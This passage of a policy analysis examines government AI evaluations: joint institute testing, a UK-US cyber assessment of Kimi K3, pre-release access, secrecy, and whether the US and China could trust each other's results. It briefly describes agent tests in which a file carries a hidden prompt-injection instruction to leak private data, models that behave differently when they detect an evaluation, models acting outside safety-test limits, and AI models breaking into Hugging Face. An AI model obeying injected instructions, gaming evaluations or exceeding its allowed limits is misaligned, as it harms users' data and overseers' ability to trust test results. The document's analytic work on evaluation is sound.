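The first exercise shows how a test's set-up can change a score. The three lead institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American and British scores were 96.4% and 94.8%.

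The teams exchanged code and transcripts to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted its final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, although the model had not changed. If a rule had required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 90%, Singapore's first result would have exempted this one.

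The institutes also got different scores on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, though this time nobody had made a mistake. The UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7 on a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer improving its instructions. A casual user might get something like the British result, but the American result is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get.

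The second exercise mainly concerned language. Companies do much of their safety work in English, but an attacker can easily translate a request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can weaken in other languages, especially those with less training data. Testing safeguards only in English may therefore overstate how well they work.

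*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, though within about 10 to 15%.

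A third model also graded every answer. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model being tested explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The automated grader accepted this, but the human grader thought the answer encouraged the user to go ahead.

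Translation also caused problems. Canada's team found that a request meant to test respect for copyright was harmless under Canadian law because T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright there since 2016. The same prompt can therefore test different things in different countries.

In the third exercise, the members tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks, with simulated tools to prevent real-world harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

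According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task. The two automated graders gave different results from human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, so they couldn't have replaced people.

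The UK, the EU and Australia ran the cyber tasks, giving each model ten attempts per task. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved by other routes, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI later saw a large gain on "The Last Ones" when it gave a much stronger model ten times as many tokens. A token limit that is more than enough for one model may therefore be too low to measure what a later model can do.

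None of the three exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The cyber tasks came closest to serious misuse, but the members used them mostly to study test methods. The other tests concerned languages, ordinary crime and the behaviour of agents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to take the results of the second exercise as a sign that any model is safe to release.

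The exercises also provided less of a cross-check than the number of members suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in each exercise. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, but Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which Singapore ran.

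A member that only translates and grades can catch a wrong grade but can't test whether the model would have done better with other settings. Adan and colleagues also note that the automated graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the United States did not take part. They found no later published exercise.

### The best-practice document

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers automatically. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, then divide the benchmark's questions into three sets. They use perhaps two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% to improve their prompts and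 settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% to produce the score they report.

Keeping the last set separate matters because testers who try dozens of prompts on the same questions will find some that score well by luck. Reporting those scores exaggerates the model's ability.

The document also asks testers to keep complete logs, state whether safeguards were on, check a sample of automated grades against human ones, and report the uncertainty in their results. It recommends starting with a small trial run, partly to check that the company hosting the model isn't supplying a degraded version. These checks would have caught some of the problems in the joint exercises. The document distinguishes between comparing models under equal conditions and finding out the most that each can do, which may take a different prompt for each model, so it does not require everyone to use the same prompts.

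The guidance excludes uplift studies, red-teaming, agent testing and the interpretation of results, the parts of testing that matter most for misuse claims. Two governments could follow every recommendation, get the same benchmark score and still disagree about whether it shows that a model is dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to agree on more practices, particularly for agents.

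### A joint assessment of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its files by July 27. Unlike the Network's exercises, this assessment was meant to establish how well a particular new model could carry out cyberattacks.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, passing several milestones. The last milestone is being able to run any code on the target. The other test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

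| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the American models averaged 49%. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Kimi K3 may still have some slight ability, because a model that could fully exploit 7% of such flaws would score zero about 5% of the time. It did reach earlier milestones, and its overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks in June.

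The gap in steps is harder to interpret because, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) notes, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 reached step 17, which is 60% of the way to the American models' 28.5, but it probably did much less than 60% of the work they did.

Kimi K3's one complete attack shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would do so. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so Kimi K3's result is compatible with the rate that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview achieved in April, 3 in 10. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American result, 7 in 10, is harder to attribute to chance, because two equally good models would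 differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the table compares the models' capabilities and doesn't show how much help an ordinary customer would get. An attacker might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

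UK AISI and CAISI called their findings preliminary. They ran only a selection of their usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines many tests, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91%. The other models' positions came from a wide range of tasks, but Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone. Its position is wrong if it is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error. UK AISI planned to run its broader tests once the model's files were public.

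The assessment gives one set of results for both institutes. Readers can't tell whether each institute ran the tests separately or they divided the work, so the joint assessment isn't evidence that the results were replicated. Outsiders can at least repeat the ExploitBench part, since the benchmark is public.

### Access before release

The institutes could test Kimi K3 without anyone's permission because it was already on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

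UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this as one of ten gaps in the country's rules and notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. Developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 to allow testing before release, but the following year Computer Weekly described reports that the institute could not get access to some of their models.

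Developers also have to consider their own government's wishes. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. The administration had since dropped the request. Britain's access had therefore depended on a US government decision as well as on the companies' goodwill. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) see reliance on that goodwill as the weak point in how the institute works.

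Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the British government had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would not require testing for every model. But in December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing, arguing that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

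That is a real risk for a country that makes few of the leading models. But under a purely voluntary system, the developer with the most worrying model may have the most reason to keep it from testers, so the models governments do see may look safer than the rest. This weakness matters especially for misuse.

American testing is voluntary too. The June executive order provides for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Record quotes the order as ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Benchmarks and cyber ranges take hours or days to run, so they fit within 30 days, but a laboratory trial like Active Site's does not.

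Existing laws in the EU, California and New York mostly specify what developers must do themselves. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for tests that others can reproduce. The Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to run its own evaluation, but it does not require a government test before each release. None of these laws requires a company to give an unreleased model to UK AISI or CAISI.

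### What stays secret, and what that costs

Outsiders can see only part of what governments learn from these tests. UK AISI publishes detailed results for some models, and its trends report draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But readers can't learn from a summary of trends what happened when a given model was tested before its release. In 2024, a committee of MPs wanted the institute to disclose which models it had tested, what it had found and whether it had asked for changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?*.

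The American process is more secretive. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had withheld the text of its voluntary framework, the measures it would use and the date when testing would start. Under the executive order, developers will receive results "as appropriate", so even they may learn little. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, warns that developers will have limited means of challenging a decision that their model is covered.

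Some of this secrecy is necessary. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain the information that an attacker lacks. Publishing the questions can also ruin a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method, but also "selective disclosure", which means withholding dangerous test material and successful ways around safeguards.

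Commercial secrets are another reason to limit sharing. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that giving the whole Network results or access before a model's release could leak valuable information to competitors and damage the institutes' relations with the companies. If so, only a few close allies will be able to check each other's most important tests.

The public has to trust the tester when nobody else can see the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. The same objection applies to secret findings about AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at CAISI, by then under its new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about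 their independence. If officials pressed for a particular finding, outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. In the 2024 exercise, the institutes found the problem with Singapore's mathematics score only because three teams had run the same test and could read each other's code and transcripts. A single government using a secret test would have reported 89.9%, and nobody would have had a reason to question it.

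Governments could make their tests easier to check without releasing dangerous material. They could state which version of a model they tested, how many tasks and attempts they used, how much computing power they allowed and whether safeguards were on. An allied institute with the necessary clearance could then repeat the secret test with its own set-up, and both governments could publish their scores side by side. This would show readers how much the result depended on who ran the test, without revealing the questions to attackers.

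## Whether rival states would accept each other's evaluations

Allied institutes can check one another's scores by exchanging code and transcripts, but the United States and China have no such arrangement. Institutions in each country have tested the other's models, and each government has commercial and strategic reasons to doubt what the other publishes.

### An eight-month gap

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the gap was about two months and that the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5.

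CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models take the place of the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

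1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model whose ability matches the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of the five subject areas. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. The lag in months comes from comparing the Chinese model's score with those of earlier American models.

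The margin of error on DeepSeek's score was 28 points. If GPT-5 also belongs near 800, American models gained about 460 points in eight months, so 28 points represents only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more, since the gap is two months on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months on those CAISI chose.

Outsiders could not repeat two of the nine tests. CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in a different programming language, and has kept it private. The nongovernmental ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 set of abstract puzzles and shows it to few people. These two tests carry about 30% of the weight among the nine, because the puzzles are the only test of abstract reasoning. They also account for much of the gap.

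| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges (public) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Average of the six other tests (public) | 92% | 87% | 88% |

DeepSeek's model did as well as Opus 4.6 on the six public tests in the last row. It fell behind on the two tests that outsiders can't repeat and on the cyber challenges, where CAISI estimated its score from a sample of the tasks. A sceptical reader in Beijing could fairly say that the eight-month figure depends on the results that are hardest to check.

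But the public tests don't separate strong models well. GPT-5.5 was far ahead on the first three rows and led DeepSeek's model by only four points on the rest, where there was little room left to improve. A lower score on a private test may mean that the developer trained its model on the public questions, or that the private test requires a different skill. CAISI's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because its private tests cover different subjects from most of its public ones.

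To guard against bias, CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. These steps make it unlikely that CAISI dropped tests that favoured the Chinese model or ran the model badly. But an institute could still choose, in advance, subjects in which it expected Chinese models to be weak.

A single lag figure also hides differences between subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to an American model from December and similar at cyber tasks to one from February. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind at cyber tasks. The gap looks smaller still when measured in percentage points. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models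 about 9% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in May, when CAISI reported the eight-month lag, and about 3% behind in October. All these figures can be correct, so each government can choose the one it prefers.

### How test results become policy

When CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof of American dominance and as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Anyone in China who read his statement first would have had grounds to treat the evaluation as advertising for American companies.

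CAISI has also mixed capability tests with political ones. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, included a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. The score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Customers may well want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the model can help with a cyberattack. Publishing both kinds of result together makes it easier for Beijing to dismiss both. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not include such a score.

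*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes that the United States quickly test Chinese models and publish the results, then write standards for a trustworthy model, and finally use those standards to restrict Chinese models. It recommends that close allies carry out regular joint assessments, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, because this would make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism".

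This argument is persuasive for third countries. A government with no stake in the rivalry may doubt an American finding about an American company's competitor, and would have less reason to doubt one that several countries had reached separately. The argument is weaker for China. The same article urges Washington to "degrade China's AI developers" through tighter chip controls and sanctions, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting the proposed standards. One standard would concern ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, yet China requires AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". The article also suggests inviting Taiwan, which Beijing would almost certainly reject.

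If a joint test is meant to justify restrictions, a Chinese company that cooperates helps build the case against itself. American officials can cite a low score as evidence that Chinese models are inferior and a high score as evidence that they are a threat, so neither result would necessarily help the company.

Test results would matter even less under one of the article's two legal precedents. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. If Washington treated Moonshot the same way, the company could pass every test and still face a ban. The other precedent, a rule on Chinese connected cars, covers a category of technology. Under a similar rule for AI, test results could help decide which models and uses to restrict.

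The article also goes beyond the published evidence when it says that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model and in every language. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model and less censored in English. If a government wants a rival to trust its measurements, it has to correct people on its own side who exaggerate them.

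Officials can also influence which results are published. According to the article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. A rival therefore has reason to wonder what remains unpublished, even if every published number is accurate.

None of this makes CAISI's measurements wrong. If the ExploitBench result for Kimi K3 were mistaken, for example, Moonshot could show the error by rerunning the test.

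### China's own tests

Chinese institutions run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an assessment of seven risks from Chinese and American models, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. The assessment used a framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework sets two thresholds for each risk, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is unacceptable.

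The laboratory found no model beyond any red line, and none beyond the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical weapons, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Anthropic and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that year about the biological risks of some of their own models. The cyber finding fits the RAND trial, in which chatbots from 2025 gave people only modest help. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, partly because researchers in both countries use many of the same public benchmarks, so any faults in those benchmarks would affect both sets of results. The models in the report are also long out of date.

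Concordia AI followed in November 2025 with a public monitoring platform that scores Chinese, American and European models on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

Western testers seem to make little use of this work. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 names two sources, its own tests and the results published by the developer, Z.ai. Z.ai had published nothing on cyber capabilities, its model's safeguards or whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. Gaps like these support the complaint in Just Security that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor document their models well. But the complaint is about companies and doesn't address the Shanghai laboratory's report. If CAISI reran one of that laboratory's tests and published the comparison, it would learn whether the laboratory's results were reliable, and China would see that CAISI took its evidence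 seriously.

Good test results may still not reach anyone who can act on them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The people who know most about testing models often lack political or regulatory authority, while those with authority can't evaluate a frontier model themselves. Two laboratories could therefore agree about a model without changing either government's position.

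### Unequal access

CAISI does not need China's cooperation to test a Chinese open-weight model. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model's files from a public website and ran the model on its own servers. It tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are filters that a developer adds around a model. All the models kept the refusal behavior they had learned in training.

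A Chinese institute could not do the same with American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and a researcher who reached one through another country would get the public version with its filters. A low score might then reflect the filters rather than the model's capabilities. Some of the strongest American models are not available to the general public.

China can check only the Chinese half of CAISI's comparisons between Chinese and American models. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult cyber challenges and that Claude Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. Z.ai can rerun the test on GLM-5.2, its own model, but has to take the American government's word for the Mythos result. Beijing could reasonably accept the claim about what GLM-5.2 can do, which depends only on the first result, and reserve judgement on how far China lags, which depends on both.

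Comparisons of safeguards raise a different fairness problem. When CAISI measured refusals, it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, and the Chinese models as bare files with no added filters. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks and answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai could object that CAISI had compared a finished product with a component, and CAISI notes that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

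CAISI's choice is right for judging misuse, because an attacker can download the same bare files. But in biology, CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing to discuss dangerous biology, but not that its advice would help anyone. Z.ai can't examine the questions because CAISI keeps them private.

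No American government is likely to adopt the obvious remedy of giving Chinese testers access to closed American models with the filters off, because that would hand a rival the cyber capabilities that the filters exist to restrict. Chinese developers could also end CAISI's easy access to their models at any time by no longer publishing the model files.

### What could persuade a rival

Five arrangements could make a result easier for a rival state to accept. They address different doubts, and a determined developer or government could cheat under any of them.

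Anyone who has the model can check its score on a public test, so others can quickly find mistakes and invented results. Public tests are also the easiest to game, because a developer can train its model on the questions or report only the benchmarks with favorable results. Both governments can easily prevent selective reporting by naming the benchmarks before the model comes out.

Agreed methods deal with disputes about how to run a test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. If CAISI had left the prompt out, Z.ai would have had a legitimate complaint. Rival states would need to agree on the prompt, the software through which the model uses tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. Each would have reason to bargain for settings that suited it. For example, a government that wanted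 its models to look harmless could insist on a low limit on computing power.

The easiest experiment to arrange would be for both governments to run the same tests on the same open-weight model and exchange transcripts. They could confirm that they had the same files by comparing cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. Neither would have to reveal a closed model. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on the 285 cyber challenges had a standard error of 2.9 points. If two teams used the same methods and each had a standard error of that size, their scores would differ by more than eight points only about 5% of the time. A larger difference would suggest that their methods differed, and the transcripts would help them find out how.

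One side could cheat in a parallel run by not trying hard, so successes should count for more than failures. A transcript of the model carrying out an attack proves that it can, provided it did not look up the solution, while a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used poor prompts. The two governments could therefore agree to accept the higher score if its transcripts passed review. This rule would work well for capabilities but not for safeguards, where a tester's poor effort raises the score by making the model look safer than it is.

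A neutral host could compare closed models without giving either side the other's files. Each country would deliver its model to machines in a third country and contribute some of the questions, and the host would return only the scores. But a developer could deliver a weakened version of its model. The host could catch crude attempts by giving the delivered model and the public one the same ordinary questions and comparing the answers. A model that did badly only on dangerous tasks would be much harder to catch.

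Who could host the evaluations is unclear. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that UK AISI has the technical credibility to play a leading part in evaluating such models. But UK AISI tests models jointly with CAISI, and until 2026 its published assessments covered only American systems, according to Just Security. In July, Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as China's attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI rules. Washington would be as wary of that body as Beijing would be of UK AISI. Singapore is a more plausible host because it has led joint tests and has good relations with both countries, although it belongs to the Network and China does not.

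Finally, the tester could keep its questions secret until after the test, so that developers could not train on them. Before testing, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file. Once it released the file, anyone could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that the tester had not replaced the questions after seeing the scores.

A dishonest tester could still prepare many sets and reveal only one. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and the tester writes 20 sets of 100 questions. The model's lowest score would typically be about 41% by luck alone. The tester could also privately try questions on an open-weight model and keep the ones the model failed. To prevent this, both sides would need to contribute questions and publish the fingerprint of every set, including unused ones. Questions that contain real weapons knowledge could not be unsealed, so for biology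 this method would work only with harmless stand-ins.

Combining these arrangements would be more convincing than using any one of them alone. A parallel run on an open-weight model, with some public questions and some sealed ones from each side, would cost little and could begin without a treaty. But it would leave out the strongest American models, which may be the ones the Chinese government most wants to know about.

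### Accepting a measurement but not the policy

Two governments can agree on an evaluation result and draw opposite conclusions from it. The US government might treat the finding that GLM-5.2 does not refuse to develop exploits as grounds for restricting Chinese models. The Chinese government could accept the same finding and argue that defenders need capable tools too, or that the benefits of cheap, open models outweigh the risk. Further testing of the model would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to weigh benefits against harms.

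Allies may diverge in the same way. Britain helped measure Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, yet Chatham House advises the British government not to follow any American ban. It argues that a ban would most hurt British firms that can't afford the leading American models. It also points out that the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face in July were American and ran on American chips, so restrictions based on nationality would not have prevented the break-in.

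A rival is more likely to accept a measurement if doing so does not commit it to a policy. Governments could therefore publish the scores separately from any recommendation, with technical staff signing the scores and politicians signing the recommendation. They could also say beforehand what result would lead them to lift a restriction. Otherwise, a country in China's position might reasonably conclude that it was being asked to prove a negative, as Iraq was before 2003. For example, Just Security's proposed standards include the absence of backdoors, which no finite set of tests can prove.

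Rival states would also be more likely to accept each other's evaluations if the evaluations did not rank countries. Both governments have most reason to take seriously the misuse claims about what terrorists or criminals could do with a model. A test of whether an open-weight model can help novices break into a network does not require comparison with an American model, and its result would matter to police in both countries.

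### The dialogue of 2026

The two governments already have a forum where they could discuss such tests. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that the two sides would draw up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead.

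China's commerce ministry says the first US-China AI dialogue took place at trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions evaluations. The two are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November" rather than "in November".

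In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list this topic and that neither government had announced a date for the November exchange. China had not publicly confirmed that testing was on the agenda.

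Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His reported remarks do not mention evaluations, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. No public report by early December described a separate November session of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange.

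Optimists say the United States and China can benefit without trusting each other. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the incident channel rests on shared vulnerabilities and does not require strategic trust first. At a Brookings Institution event covered by China Daily, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, even information that is already public. He also thought official talks were valuable because they signal to Chinese institutions that their leaders approve of such contact.

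At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to contain models during tests and how to test models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. These subjects are promising because neither country gains from poor containment. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists failures in both countries, in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 and several American models acted outside the intended limits of their safety tests. It concludes that expectations for the talks should be low but not zero.

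Recent events support the sceptics. On September 8, less than two weeks before Bessent announced the dialogue, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation "groundless". Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told Lim and Kok that little would change in the competition itself, and doubted whether the two sides would use the incident channel effectively. Earlier hotlines give that doubt some support. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

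James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control is the wrong model for now because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. He thought shared standards and guidelines were more realistic. His point about data is partly an argument for joint testing, since parallel runs would produce some of the missing data.

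Some American arguments for talking to China are also likely to make Chinese officials more guarded. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue lets Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Test results would provide this kind of information. A detailed report on where a model's safeguards fail would help its developer fix them, but it would also help a rival's intelligence agency attack systems that use the model.

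The sceptics are probably right about joint tests of the strongest closed models, which would require each government to reveal more than it now shows many of its allies. Their case against joint tests of open-weight models is weaker, because anyone can already download those models and neither side would reveal any secrets by comparing results.
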